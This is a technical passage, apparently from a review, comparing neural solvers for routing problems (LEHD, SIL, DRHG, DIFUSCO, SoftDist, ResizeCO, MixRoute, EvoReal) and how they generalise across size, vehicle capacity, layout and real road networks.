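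3. It stretches the kept cities to the unit square, and a six-layer network chooses among them.

Both networks learn from the length of the finished tours, on uniform instances of 100 nodes. With greedy decoding, L2R's gap on the TSP was 4.5% at 1,000 cities and 4.8% at both 10,000 and 100,000. It was 5.0% on a single instance with 10 million cities, which took 96 hours on one graphics card. The time grows steeply because the scoring network processes most of the unvisited cities at every step. On 100,000 customers, L2R's plans were 1.6% shorter than those of HGS and took two minutes instead of six hours, though HGS is a weak baseline at that size.

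The learned list accounts for only a small part of this. When Zhou, Wang and Lin replaced it with the nearest neighbours and trained the rest in the same way, the average gap rose from 8.6% to 9.0% on 33 large TSPLIB instances, and it rose from 11.6% to 13.1% on ten CVRP instances with 3,000 to 30,000 customers. Most of the learned list's advantage came from a few instances. On d2103, another drilling problem, the nearest-neighbour list contained the right next city at 1,988 of 2,103 steps and the learned list at 2,000. Those 12 extra steps came with a drop in the gap from 20.5% to 8.1%, since one wrong choice can force many bad moves after it.

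### Rebuilding a finished tour in pieces

A solver can also start with a poor tour and repair it. LEHD is well suited to this because it was trained on stretches of optimal tours. Random re-construction, which Luo and colleagues introduced with LEHD, picks a stretch of the tour and a direction at random, keeps the two end cities fixed, has the network rebuild the order in between, and keeps the result if it is shorter.

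In the drilling example, suppose the procedure picks the stretch J–C–D–E–B, which is 10.4 cm long. J and B stay fixed and the network reorders C, D and E. The path J–E–D–C–B is only 8 cm long, and substituting it gives the 18 cm tour. The network repairs a mistake it made on a ten-hole board by solving a five-hole problem.

At 1,000 cities, re-construction reduced LEHD's gap from 3.2% to 1.4% after 50 rounds and to 0.72% after 1,000 rounds. For 128 instances, the first tours took 1.6 minutes, 50 rounds took 22 minutes and 1,000 rounds took seven hours. Re-construction also helped POMO, reducing its gap from 40.6% to 16.3% after 1,000 rounds. But 1,000 rounds cannot make up for very bad initial tours. At 10,000 cities, Zhou, Wang and Lin found that 1,000 rounds reduced LEHD's gap from 27.2% to 12.5%.

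*Self-Improved Learning for Scalable Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-improved learning (SIL), which uses these repairs as training data. The network rebuilds many separate stretches of a large tour in parallel, each with at most 1,000 cities. After 100 rounds, it trains for 20 epochs to imitate the improved tours, then repeats the cycle. It therefore needs no labels from an outside solver. As in LEHD's training, one tour supplies many stretches, so the training sets can be small, with 200 instances at 5,000 and 10,000 cities and 100 instances at 50,000 and 100,000.

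SIL also replaces full attention, which would need too much memory at these sizes. In each layer, two vectors that represent the ends of the path collect information from all the cities and then pass it back to them. This takes about 4m comparisons for m cities instead of m². For 1,000 cities, that is about 4,000 comparisons instead of a million.

SIL's published gaps after 1,000 rounds of re-construction are 0.82% at 1,000 cities, 1.8% at 5,000 and 2.2% at 10,000. SIL trains a separate network for each size, which takes between one and ten days, so these are not zero-shot results. When Zhou, Wang and Lin ran the network trained at 1,000 cities on problems with 100,000, its greedy gap was 18.0%, and 1,000 rounds of re-construction reduced it to 6.9%.

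### Repairing a region instead of a stretch

Two cities can be close on the map but far apart in the order of the tour, for instance when the tour passes through a district, leaves and returns much later. No short stretch of the tour contains both, so re-construction cannot connect them. *Destroy and Repair Using Hyper-Graphs for Routing* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore removes all the edges around a cluster of neighbouring cities, wherever those cities come in the tour.

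Removing edges from a tour leaves isolated cities and intact stretches. The DRHG method represents each stretch by its two end cities and a fixed link between them. For example, if DRHG removes the edges around 100 neighbouring cities in a 1,000-city tour and the rest falls into ten stretches, the network receives 100 single cities and 20 end cities, or 120 nodes instead of 1,000. The network builds a tour through these nodes, and whenever it enters a stretch at one end it must leave at the other. DRHG then puts the inner cities back. The size of the network's input depends on how much of the tour DRHG removes, not on the size of the instance.

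DRHG starts from a random insertion solution and runs 1,000 of these rounds. After supervised training on 100-city instances, its gap was 0.01% at 200 cities and 0.11% at 500. For larger instances, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 10,000 instances of 1,000 cities, and they report better results than SIL's at sizes up to 10,000. The method works less well for vehicle routing, with a gap of 7.7% at 1,000 customers. In that setting, each round removes every edge at the depot, so the network has to choose the first and last customers of every route again. Li and colleagues say this design needs improvement.

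### Dividing the problem before solving it

For vehicle routing, *GLOP* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2023) first uses a one-shot network to divide the customers into groups, each of which becomes a TSP. It then cuts each TSP tour into short paths, rescales them to the unit square, and re-solves them with step-by-step networks. *H-TSP* (2023) instead builds the tour from scratch. An upper network picks up to 200 unvisited cities, a lower network connects them to the route so far, and the two alternate until every city is visited.

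Zhou, Wang and Lin tested GLOP and H-TSP on uniform maps. On the TSP, GLOP's gap grew slowly, from 2.9% at 1,000 cities to 5.1% at 100,000, while H-TSP's was 6.7% at 1,000 cities and 8.4% at 10,000. GLOP did much worse on the CVRP, with a gap of 11.4% at 1,000 customers. The SIL paper objects that dividing a problem ignores the connections between its parts and can rule out the best solution before any routing starts. This objection is stronger for the CVRP. GLOP can re-cut a TSP tour at different places in later rounds, but if it assigns a customer to the wrong vehicle, better routing within each group cannot undo the mistake.

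### Guiding a classical solver

A network can also guide a classical solver instead of building the tour itself. *NeuroLKH* (2021) trains a sparse graph network to score edges and compute a penalty for each city. LKH then uses the scores instead of spanning trees to choose its short candidate lists, and uses the penalties to adjust the distances that guide its search. A local view does less harm here because LKH keeps exchanging edges until it finds no further improvement, whereas a network that builds a single tour cannot undo a move. One NeuroLKH network, trained on a range of sizes, also generalized to much larger instances.

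The network helps most when the solver has little time. *NeuroLKH* includes tests on Solomon's benchmark, whose instances have 100 customers and fixed delivery times. On instance R202, short runs ended on average 3.6% above the best known solution with LKH and 2.5% above it with NeuroLKH. Runs about sixty times as long averaged 0.47% and 0.19% above it. On R203, the long runs of the two solvers gave almost equal results.

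## Heatmap and diffusion solvers: how much comes from the network and how much from search

A larger family of solvers divides the work much as NeuroLKH does. A network scores every possible edge, and a separate procedure turns the table of scores, called a heatmap, into a tour. Some of these solvers have very small gaps at 1,000 cities and more. But a good search can find a short tour even from a poor heatmap, so measuring the network's contribution requires running the same search again with a trivial heatmap.

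### Searching with a table of scores

Fu, Qiu and Zha (2020), in *Generalize a Small Pre-trained Model to Arbitrarily Large TSP Instances*, trained a graph network on 990,000 small instances of the same size that Concorde had solved. For each pair of cities i and j, the network estimates P_ij, the probability that the optimal tour uses the edge between them.

To score a larger map, their program picks the city it has covered least often and takes a patch of the nearest cities, with as many cities as a training instance. It stretches the patch to the unit square, as INViT does, and runs the network on it. It repeats this until the patches have covered every city a set number of times. The program then averages each edge's score over all patches that contain it and drops edges that score below 0.0001.

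Fu and colleagues call the search that follows Monte Carlo tree search, after the method used in game-playing programs. It starts from a complete tour and changes it with k-opt moves, which delete k edges and reconnect the pieces with k new ones. When a move needs a new edge from city i, each candidate j gets a potential

Z_ij = W_ij / Ω_i + α · √( ln(M + 1) / (Q_ij + 1) ),

and the search picks j with a probability proportional to it. The weight W_ij starts at 100 · P_ij, and Ω_i is the average weight of the edges at i. M counts all the moves tried so far and Q_ij counts how often the search has tried this edge, so the second term favours neglected edges. Whenever a move shortens the tour, the weights of its new edges go up. If no sampled move helps, the search starts again from another random tour, and when time runs out it returns the best tour it has found.

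Suppose a heatmap on 1,000 cities gives one edge a probability of 0.5, and the scores at each city add up to 1. That edge has a weight of 50 and the average weight is 0.1, so the first term is 50/0.1 = 500. With α = 1, the second term stays below 4 even after a million moves. The search will therefore hardly ever try an edge that a confident heatmap wrongly scores near zero. If all entries of the heatmap are equal, the first term starts at 1 for every edge, and the search soon depends on the weights that its own successful moves have raised.

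### Diffusion

*DIFUSCO* (Sun and Yang, 2023) uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to keep a one-shot network from blending two equally good tours.

Training starts from a solved instance, written as a table with a 1 for every edge of the tour and a 0 for every other edge. The program then flips entries at random over up to 1,000 small steps. With Sun and Yang's schedule, about 10% of the entries differ from the original after 100 steps and about 42% after 300. After 1,000 steps, each entry is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A 100-city tour uses 100 of the 4,950 possible edges, so after 100 steps the table holds about 90 true edges and 475 false ones. The network receives the map, the corrupted table and the step number, and learns to predict the original table.

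To solve a new instance, the program starts with a table of random 0s and 1s and removes the noise in rounds. In each round, the network predicts the clean table and the program draws a slightly less noisy table that fits the prediction. Sun and Yang normally use 50 rounds. If the instance has two good tours, the early rounds may by chance draw more edges from one, and later rounds can complete that tour because the network receives the edges drawn so far. After the last round, the program keeps the network's probabilities as the heatmap. Extra rounds are a better use of computation than extra samples. Four samples of 20 rounds each did about as well as 1,024 samples of one round and ran 18.5 times as fast.

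Greedy decoding, the simplest way to get a tour from the heatmap, sorts the edges by score divided by length and adds them one by one, skipping any that conflict with those already chosen. The table shows the effect of adding 2-opt or tree search. Sun and Yang trained a separate network for each size, on solutions from LKH-3, so none of these results tests a network at a size it wasn't trained on.

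| Solver | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO, greedy decoding only | 10.85% | 13.06% | 36.75% |
| DIFUSCO, greedy decoding and 2-opt | 1.49% | 1.90% | 3.10% |
| DIFUSCO, tree search | 0.46% | 1.17% | 2.58% |
| Farthest insertion | 10.57% | 11.25% | 12.29% |

Without search, DIFUSCO does worse than farthest insertion at all three sizes. At 500 cities, 2-opt removes most of the excess in about two seconds for the whole test set. The network still helps: at 100 cities, 2-opt alone has a gap of 3.54%, while DIFUSCO followed by 2-opt has a gap of 0.24%.

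The tree-search row also includes other search steps. At 10,000 cities, greedy decoding and 2-opt process DIFUSCO's heatmap before the tree search uses it. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) reports that skipping these steps raises the gap from 2.69% to 45.20%. At 1,000 cities, however, the raw heatmap gave better tours than the processed one.

### SoftDist: a heatmap without a network

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested the value of the networks directly. They kept the tree search and replaced the learned heatmap with a softmax over distances, which they call SoftDist:

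Φ_ij = exp(−d_ij / τ) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik / τ).

The only adjustable number is τ, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance. Xia and colleagues tried different values on random instances and kept the one that gave the shortest tours after the search. The best values were 0.0066 at 500 cities, 0.0051 at 1,000 and 0.0018 at 10,000. Each is about a third of the expected distance to the nearest neighbour at that size, so the rule is nearly the same at every size when distances are measured relative to that expected distance. At 1,000 cities, three neighbours at distances 0.016, 0.024 and 0.032 get scores in the ratio 80 : 17 : 3.

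The next table compares heatmaps under different search settings. DIMES is trained by reinforcement learning, and UTSP, by Yimeng Min, Yiwei Bai and Carla Gomes, learns without labels. Xia and colleagues ran the default settings and the settings from the UTSP paper, which use less than half the search time. The "tuned" columns come from *Beyond the Heatmap*, which tuned the search separately for each heatmap.

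| Heatmap | 1,000, default | 1,000, UTSP settings | 1,000, tuned | 10,000, default | 10,000, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all edges equal) | – | 1.85% | 1.16% | – | 3.79% |
| SoftDist | 2.20% | 1.73% | 0.80% | 3.13% | 2.94% |
| Fu and colleagues | 2.37% | 1.58% | 1.09% | 3.80% | 3.02% |
| DIMES | 2.44% | 2.11% | 1.11% | 3.23% | 3.05% |
| UTSP | 4.40% | 1.65% | 1.53% | – | – |
| DIFUSCO | 1.18% | 1.56% | 0.53% | 2.77% | 2.36% |

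With the default settings, SoftDist beats every learned heatmap except DIFUSCO, and the same holds at 500 cities. DIFUSCO took about 12 minutes to compute its heatmaps for the 1,000-city test set, while SoftDist took a fraction of a second.

Xia and colleagues blame how the networks are trained. A heatmap network learns to match solved tours or to reduce an estimate of tour length, without running the search that will use its output. By contrast, they tuned SoftDist's one parameter with the search running.

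When LKH-3 ran on the same processor for the same time as the tree search, DIFUSCO's gap was about 13 times LKH-3's at 1,000 cities and three times at 10,000.

### The reply, and a fairer test

In *Comment on paper*, Min (2024), the first author of UTSP, disputes the claim that SoftDist outperforms learned heatmaps. Min objects that Xia and colleagues did not compute all the heatmaps on the same hardware, and that they tuned τ but no setting of the other methods. UTSP's published time also includes saving and loading its heatmaps, while SoftDist's does not. When the times are counted the same way, both methods take about 1.45 minutes at 1,000 cities, and UTSP has the smaller gap, 1.65% against 1.73%.

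Min is right that UTSP wins that comparison, which contradicts a general claim that SoftDist is better. But the lead is only 0.08 percentage points, and the timing correction matters little because UTSP's heatmaps take about a second to compute. With the same settings at 500 cities, SoftDist is slightly ahead, with a gap of 1.03% against UTSP's 1.09%. Those settings came from the UTSP paper, and under the default settings UTSP's gap is twice SoftDist's. Min also does not address the search without a heatmap, which reached 1.85%, so UTSP's trained network improved the gap by only 0.2 points.

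The complaint about one-sided tuning is more serious, and *Beyond the Heatmap* addresses it by running the same grid search over the tree search's settings for every heatmap. In short runs at 10,000 cities, the gap for DIMES ranged from 4.86% to 91.31% depending only on these settings. After tuning, DIFUSCO's gap at 1,000 cities is less than half the gap without a heatmap, so its network does contribute. At that size, the heatmaps from DIMES and from Fu and colleagues are barely better than none, UTSP's is worse, and SoftDist beats all three.

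*Beyond the Heatmap* also introduces a simple heatmap, GT-Prior, which uses as scores how often an optimal tour goes from a city to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest and so on. These frequencies come from solved instances, so GT-Prior is partly learned, but the learned part is only a short list of numbers. After tuning, its gap is 0.85% at 1,000 cities, larger than DIFUSCO's, and 2.13% at 10,000 cities, smaller than DIFUSCO's.

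The comparison changes further when the test size differs from the training size. DIFUSCO's network, trained on 500-city instances, has a gap of 5.27% on 10,000-city instances, which is worse than the 3.79% without a heatmap. GT-Prior's frequencies from 500-city instances still give a gap of 2.13%, because a neighbour's rank means the same thing on a map of any size.

### Newer diffusion solvers at unfamiliar sizes

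Later diffusion solvers need fewer rounds and alternate them with search. *Fast T2T* (2025) reports that its network does better in one round than earlier diffusion solvers do in 100, and runs about 17 times as fast. *PISG* (2026) describes GenSCO, a Transformer-based solver that repeatedly corrupts and regenerates its current solution and can apply 2-opt in each cycle.

In *MaskCO*, Chen, Li and Yan (2026) hide edges instead of flipping entries. For each training example, they hide a randomly chosen fraction of an optimal tour's edges and train the network to fill them in. At test time, MaskCO starts with every edge hidden, completes a tour, then hides part of it and rebuilds that part. They report gaps more than 99% smaller than those of earlier neural solvers on problems such as the TSP.

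These solvers can fail badly far from their training size. Davidovitch and colleagues ran the released networks trained on 1,000 cities on 10,000-city maps, and the gap was 25% for GenSCO and 5.3% for MaskCO. The networks trained on 100 cities had gaps of 389% and 362% respectively, meaning tours almost five times as long as they should be. The settings allowed at most 1,000 2-opt moves per cycle, probably too few to repair a bad tour through 10,000 cities. DIFUSCO, also trained on 100 cities and followed by 2-opt, had a gap of 6.75%.

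### ResizeCO: more training at the target size

Davidovitch and colleagues designed a solver, ResizeCO, for this situation. It builds on MaskCO and is first trained on solved small instances, but it differs from MaskCO in its encoder, second stage of training and final search.

In each encoder layer, a small graph network first averages information over every city's nearest neighbours. The layer computes its attention queries and keys from the result, so how strongly one city attends to another depends on the surroundings of both. This change keeps attention on nearby cities as the map grows. Each neighbourhood holds a tenth of all cities, with a minimum of 20, so on large maps it covers a fixed share of the cities, much like the graphs that transferred best for Joshi and colleagues.

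The second stage uses larger maps without solutions. One pass of the network gives a heatmap, and a random walk turns it into a tour. From the current city i, the walk moves to an unvisited city j with probability

P_ij / (sum of P_ik over all unvisited cities k).

Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact probability of the tour, which reinforcement learning needs. ResizeCO draws a group of 8 to 64 tours for each map, shortens each with a limited number of 2-opt moves, and gives tour g the advantage

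A_g = (mean length of the group − length of g) / standard deviation of the lengths.

This is POMO's shared baseline with a division by the standard deviation. The method, group relative policy optimization, was developed for language models.

Running 2-opt before measuring the length brings some search into training, which partly answers Xia and colleagues' criticism. The number of moves has to stay small, because if 2-opt turned all the tours in a group into the same tour, the network would have no differences to learn from. The random walk also matters, because the network either failed to improve or got worse when Davidovitch and colleagues drew the training tours by greedy edge sorting instead.

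ResizeCO's final search runs on the GPU and replaces 2-opt with k-opt moves of up to five edges. LKH-3 builds such a move as a chain of exchanges, following one chain at a time and backtracking when the chain stops gaining. ResizeCO extends up to 131,072 partial chains in parallel, keeps those with the largest gains at each step, and applies many finished, non-overlapping moves at once.

The table gives gaps on the TSP, with total times for 128 instances at 500 and 1,000 cities and for 16 instances at 10,000. The first size in each row is the size of the solved instances used for training.

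| Sizes | ResizeCO | GenSCO | MaskCO | LKH-3, shortest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 500 | 0.33%, 2.6 s | 3.88%, 2.5 s | 3.99%, 1 s | 0.12%, 8.6 s |
| 500 → 1,000 | 0.21%, 5.9 s | 0.25%, 20 s | 0.66%, 23 s | 0.14%, 23 s |
| 1,000 → 10,000 | 2.05%, 34 s | 25.0%, 3.4 min | 5.26%, 3.4 min | 0.085%, 5.6 min |

ResizeCO is the fastest of the four at 10,000 cities, but its gap is 24 times LKH-3's. Even drawing 32 tours per instance, which takes 8.8 minutes, reduces the gap only to 1.83%. The speed comparison also favours ResizeCO because it ran on a graphics card, while LKH-3 ran on a single processor core. The 16 instances are independent, so 16 cores could in principle finish LKH-3's work in about 21 seconds.

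### Where ResizeCO's improvement comes from

Davidovitch and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the gap again:

| Version | 100 → 500 | 500 → 1,000 | 100 → 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.33% | 0.21% | 0.81% |
| No training at the target size | 2.71% | 0.77% | 3.23% |
| No training on small instances first | 2.29% | 2.75% | 2.67% |
| No graph network in the encoder | 0.52% | 0.27% | 2.42% |
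| No parallel k-opt search | 0.46% | 0.28% | 1.29% |

In going from 100 to 500 cities, training at the target size reduces the gap by 2.4 percentage points, and the stronger search reduces it by 0.13. The encoder hardly matters for this step but matters a great deal in going from 100 to 1,000. The contributions are not additive, because each component changes how much the others can improve the result. Training on small instances first is also essential, which agrees with what Joshi and colleagues found about training directly on 200 cities.

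ResizeCO trained for 200,000 steps on 500-city maps, so that size is in its training distribution and the 0.33% gap is not a zero-shot result. Without this second stage, the gap was 2.71%, which shows how well the network transfers to a new size. On the same test, BQ-NCO and LEHD, which also trained on 100 cities, had gaps of 1.19% and 1.53% without any search. The second stage is still useful because it removes the need for solved large instances. It also doesn't need a separate run for every size, since a single run on mixed sizes gave gaps of 0.36% at 500 cities, 0.97% at 1,000 and 4.27% at 10,000.

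None of these ablations runs the parallel k-opt search on a heatmap made without a network, such as SoftDist or GT-Prior, so they cannot show how close that search alone would come to ResizeCO's quality. GT-Prior with a tuned tree search reached 2.13% at 10,000 cities, close to ResizeCO's 2.05%, but took 17 minutes.

ResizeCO's results on vehicle routing look stronger. It was trained on solved instances of 1,000 customers and then on unsolved instances of 10,000, and its plans for 10,000 customers were 0.1% shorter than those HGS found in four-hour runs. But HGS is a weak baseline at this size, and the test instances keep the vehicle capacity of 50 used in training. Each route therefore serves about ten customers, as in a small instance, and a plan for 10,000 customers has roughly a thousand routes.

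On CVRPLIB instances with 7,000 to 15,000 customers and 21 to 100 customers per route, the same network had a gap of 8.64%, compared with 18.37% for MaskCO. These instances differ from the training data in both layout and route length, so the result does not show which difference increases the gap more.

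## Other shifts: layout, vehicle capacity and real roads

Researchers test shifts other than size by keeping the number of customers fixed and changing the vehicle capacity, the placement of the points or the distances between them. Each of these changes can worsen a network's solutions as much as an increase in size does.

### Vehicle capacity

With the usual mean demand of 5, a vehicle serves about ten customers per route at the training capacity of 50. At capacity 500 it serves about a hundred, which is the whole instance. The total demand of 100 customers averages 500 with a standard deviation of 26, so one vehicle is enough in about half of these instances and the rest need a second route. At capacity 10 a vehicle serves about two customers, and two customers picked at random fit in one vehicle only 56% of the time.

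Plans get shorter as vehicle capacity increases, approaching the length of a plain TSP tour. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports mean plan lengths of 59.8 at capacity 10, 15.6 at capacity 50 and 7.87 at capacity 500. A TSP tour through the same points averages 7.80.

The network's input also changes, because the network receives each demand divided by the vehicle capacity. These values lie between 0.02 and 0.18 in training but between 0.002 and 0.018 at capacity 500, so all of them fall below the training range.

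Luo, Wu and colleagues tested nine published networks, all trained on 100 customers and capacity 50, at seven capacities with 10,000 instances each. The table shows the gaps to HGS for five of the networks with greedy decoding. The average covers all seven capacities.

| Network | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model | 45.2% | 7.7% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 27.2% | 23.8% |
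| POMO | 20.3% | 3.7% | 11.2% | 22.5% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| INViT | 17.4% | 7.9% | 11.1% | 14.4% | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| LEHD | 36.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| BQ-NCO | 18.0% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 8.2% | 7.2% |

The heavy-decoder models, LEHD and BQ-NCO, perform fairly well when vehicle capacity is larger but not when it is small. At capacity 10, LEHD does worse than POMO.

Part of POMO's 129% gap at 1,000 customers probably comes from longer routes rather than from the number of customers. Those instances had a vehicle capacity of 250, and in this test, with only 100 customers, POMO's gap is already 22% at capacity 200 and 30% at capacity 300.

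Luo, Wu and colleagues argue that different capacities call for different strategies. In their tests, a POMO network trained on the TSP had a gap of 2.5% on CVRP instances with capacity 500, smaller than that of any network trained on the CVRP. At capacity 10, a POMO network trained on the open vehicle routing problem, in which vehicles do not return to the depot, had a gap of 1.9%. The second result is weaker evidence, because that network specialised in capacity 10, while the CVRP networks had only trained at 50.

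Their remedy is to draw a new capacity between 10 and 500 for every training instance. They trained an LEHD-style network this way on one million instances solved by HGS. They also added a multi-expert module with three alternative sets of final layers. Each set handles instances from one third of the capacity range.

| Training | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity 50 only | 45.6% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.3% | 10.8% |
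| Capacities 10 to 500 | 1.9% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Capacities 10 to 500, with experts | 1.5% | 3.8% | 3.7% | 0.9% | 1.9% |

Varied training accounts for 8.4 of the 8.9 points of improvement. It makes the network slightly worse at capacities 50 and 100, but the experts recover most of that loss. Some of the experts' benefit may come from added depth, since each set of experts adds three attention layers.

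Mixing capacities works better within each batch than across batches. The gap at capacity 100 was 3.7% with mixed batches, but 5.0% when all instances in a batch shared one random capacity. Luo, Wu and colleagues suspect that single-capacity batches pull the weights in a different direction at every update.

Models also specialise to the width of the delivery time windows they are trained on. A POMO network trained on windows of standard width had a gap of 11.4% at that width and 33.6% on the widest windows. Training on varied widths cut its average gap from 19.6% to 12.1%, and adding experts cut it further, to 11.6%.

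### Layout

A network trained on uniformly distributed points may be used on points that follow towns, coastlines or rows of drill holes. Yi and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well MixRoute, their version of POMO with mixed normalisation, handles such changes. The benchmark has 179 settings that differ from the training data, across the TSP, the CVRP and the CVRP with time windows. All instances have 100 nodes.

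Clustered layouts place customers in dense patches, such as two towns with a few customers along the road between them. Exploded layouts leave a hole, as a lake or an airport would. A rotated grid is a ten-by-ten lattice whose points are shifted slightly before the whole grid is turned by a random angle. The rotation changes the coordinates but not the best routes.

The table gives CVRP gaps for POMO, MixRoute and AMDKD-POMO. AMDKD-POMO is a POMO network that learned from several teacher networks, each trained on a different layout. The gaps are measured against LKH-3 with a limit of 100 trials. The networks sometimes beat this reference, so the gaps are useful mainly for comparing the networks with each other.

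| Layout | POMO | MixRoute | AMDKD-POMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (as in training) | −0.9% | −1.0% | −0.8% |
| Exploded | −0.2% | −0.3% | 0.0% |
| Rotated grid | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| Clustered | 3.3% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Thin ring around the depot | 43.3% | −3.3% | 5.1% |
| Two thin lines, one with 75% of customers | 50.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

POMO's gap on the grid is 1.4% both before and after rotation, so rotation does not hurt it. Holes in the layout have little effect. POMO fails when the customers lie almost on a line or a circle, and MixRoute avoids most of this loss even though it trains only on uniformly distributed points.

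MixRoute applies instance (IN), layer (LN) and batch normalisation (BN) to each embedding x. A small learned gate then sets the weights for each city:

g = softmax(W [x ; x̄] + b)

output = (1 − α) x + α (g₁ IN(x) + g₂ LN(x) + g₃ BN(x)),

where x̄ is the mean embedding of the instance and α is a learned number between 0 and 1. At the start of training b is (0, 0, 1), which on its own gives batch normalisation 58% of the weight and the other two 21% each.

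Much of the improvement comes from removing the instance normalisation in POMO's original network. Yi and colleagues trained the same network with and without it and averaged the CVRP gaps over nine families of layout, changed demands and changed capacities.

| Normalisation | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Instance (original POMO) | 3.17% |
| Layer | 1.76% |
| None | 1.41% |
| All three, equal weights | 1.20% |
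| Batch | 1.06% |
| All three, learned gate (MixRoute) | 0.88% |

Batch normalisation alone brings more than 90% of the gain. Yi and colleagues credit the mixing itself, but an equal mixture does worse than batch normalisation alone, so the learned gate matters. Joshi and colleagues found that batch normalisation transferred badly across problem sizes. That weakness cannot show up on this benchmark because its problem size never changes.

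MixRoute helps with some shifts but not all. When the vehicle capacity changed, its gap was 3.4%, compared with 8.3% for POMO and 1.7% for the network that Luo, Wu and colleagues trained on varied capacities. When the width of the time windows changed, its gap was 12.6%, compared with 7.7% for POMO. On seven sets of CVRPLIB instances with up to 1,000 nodes, it reduced POMO's average gap from 11.8% to 7.9%.

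### Diversifying the training data

A more common approach is to train on many kinds of instances. In *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) treat each combination of size and layout as a separate task and use meta-learning to look for initial weights that adapt quickly to a new task.

Each round of meta-training has an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop copies the current weights θ₀ and takes K ordinary training steps on instances of one task, which gives adapted weights θ_K. The outer loop measures the adapted network's loss on fresh instances of that task and changes θ₀ to reduce it:

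θ₀ ← θ₀ − β Σ_i w_i ∇L_i(θ_K) · ∂θ_K/∂θ₀,

where i runs over the tasks in the round, w_i is the weight of task i and β is the step size. The last factor describes how a change in the starting weights affects the adapted ones. Computing it takes second derivatives, so Zhou, Wu and colleagues stop doing so partway through training and use only first derivatives afterwards.

A toy case with a single weight θ shows how this differs from training on a mixture. Suppose two tasks have losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)². Training on both minimises their sum, which gives θ = 0.8. With one adaptation step of size 0.1 on each task, the losses after the step are 0.64θ² and 0.16(θ − 1)², and their sum is smallest at θ = 0.2. The step moves θ most of the way to the second task's optimum, so the starting point can stay close to the first task's optimum. Without the adaptation step, the total loss is 2.6 at θ = 0.2,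 compared with 0.8 at θ = 0.8.

Meta-learning therefore suits users who can fine-tune on a few instances of their own. Zhou, Wu and colleagues report that it also improved POMO without fine-tuning. They train on small instances first and gradually move to larger ones, and at each size they consider how far the current network falls behind LKH-3 on each layout. Yi and colleagues did not include this model in their main comparison, so it is unclear whether it beats mixed normalisation.

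Both approaches need someone to choose which layouts to include. *Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoReal, a method that instead uses a language model, OpenAI's o3, to write programs that generate instances.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues took 70 TSPLIB instances with fewer than 5,000 cities, set 22 aside and sorted the other 48 into three types: repeated motifs, grid-like layouts, and clustered or irregular layouts. They separate the last two types by dividing the standard deviation of the nearest-neighbour distances by their mean, with a threshold of 0.5. The theoretical ratio for uniformly random points away from the border is 0.52, so an ordinary training instance falls just on the irregular side.

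For each instance type, o3 writes a population of generators. The system scores a generator by briefly fine-tuning a trained solver on its output and measuring the gap on the real instances of that type. o3 then compares pairs of generators, combines them, and modifies the best one. Full fine-tuning runs first on 100-city instances from the best generators and then on real library instances.

With 50 rounds of re-construction, LEHD's average gap on all 70 instances fell from 2.48% to 1.05%. But 48 of those instances were used to select the generators, and some were also used to fine-tune the network. The extended version of the paper (2025) reports results on the other 22, which are a fairer test. There, LEHD's gap fell from 5.5% to 2.2%, and POMO's from 58% to 27%. On the 52-city instance berlin52, POMO's gap fell from 25% to 0.9%. LEHD got slightly worse on a few instances, including the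 drilling problem d2103, where its gap rose from 5.3% to 5.7%.

The next table separates the phases for LEHD with greedy decoding. In this experiment the real training instances had at most 500 cities.

| Fine-tuning of LEHD | Under 200 cities | 200 to 999 | 1,000 to 4,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 3.1% | 11.3% |
| Real instances only | 2.6% | 3.2% | 8.7% |
| Generated instances only | 2.0% | 2.4% | 6.1% |
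| Both | 1.4% | 2.4% | 5.4% |

Training on generated instances of only 100 cities nearly halved the gap on instances of 1,000 or more cities. Much of the gap on library instances that seems to come from their size therefore comes from their layout.

The language model accounts for only part of the gain from fine-tuning. On the repeated-motif type, POMO's gap was 22.2% without fine-tuning, 19.8% after fine-tuning with a hand-written generator and 16.5% after fine-tuning with the evolved ones. This comparison uses the same instances that guided the evolution, which favours the evolved generators.

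For the CVRP, the starting generator also varies the vehicle capacity, so that a vehicle can serve between 3 and 25 customers of average demand. POMO's gap on the 100 instances of the CVRPLIB set X fell from 21.5% to 4.9%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of layout from that of capacity, and the fine-tuning had used 70 of the 100 instances.

### Real roads

Coordinates alone don't determine travel distances on real roads. Suppose the streets around the 3 km by 4 km rectangle are one-way and run A–B–C–D–A. The tour in that order is 14 km long. In the opposite order, each leg has to go the long way round the block, so the tour is 42 km long.

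Now suppose the city reverses the one-way system. The best tour reverses too, but the coordinates stay the same. A network that receives only coordinates must therefore produce the same probabilities in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. More training can't fix this, because the input doesn't include street directions. Training on straight-line distances also doesn't teach the network to distinguish a tour from its reverse, since the two have equal length.

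In *RRNCO*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built training data from real streets. In each of 100 cities, they picked 1,000 street locations within a 3 km by 3 km square. They then used an open-source routing program and OpenStreetMap data to compute two tables, one of driving distances and one of driving times, covering every pair of locations in both directions. Each instance is a random selection of these locations with the matching entries from both tables. Eighty cities supply the training data, and the other twenty appear only in tests.

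The RRNCO network gives each location two embeddings, one for its role as an origin and one for its role as a destination. Each embedding combines the location's coordinates with its distances to a few sampled locations. The chance of sampling a location is inversely proportional to its distance. A learned gate sets the relative weight of the coordinates and the distances.

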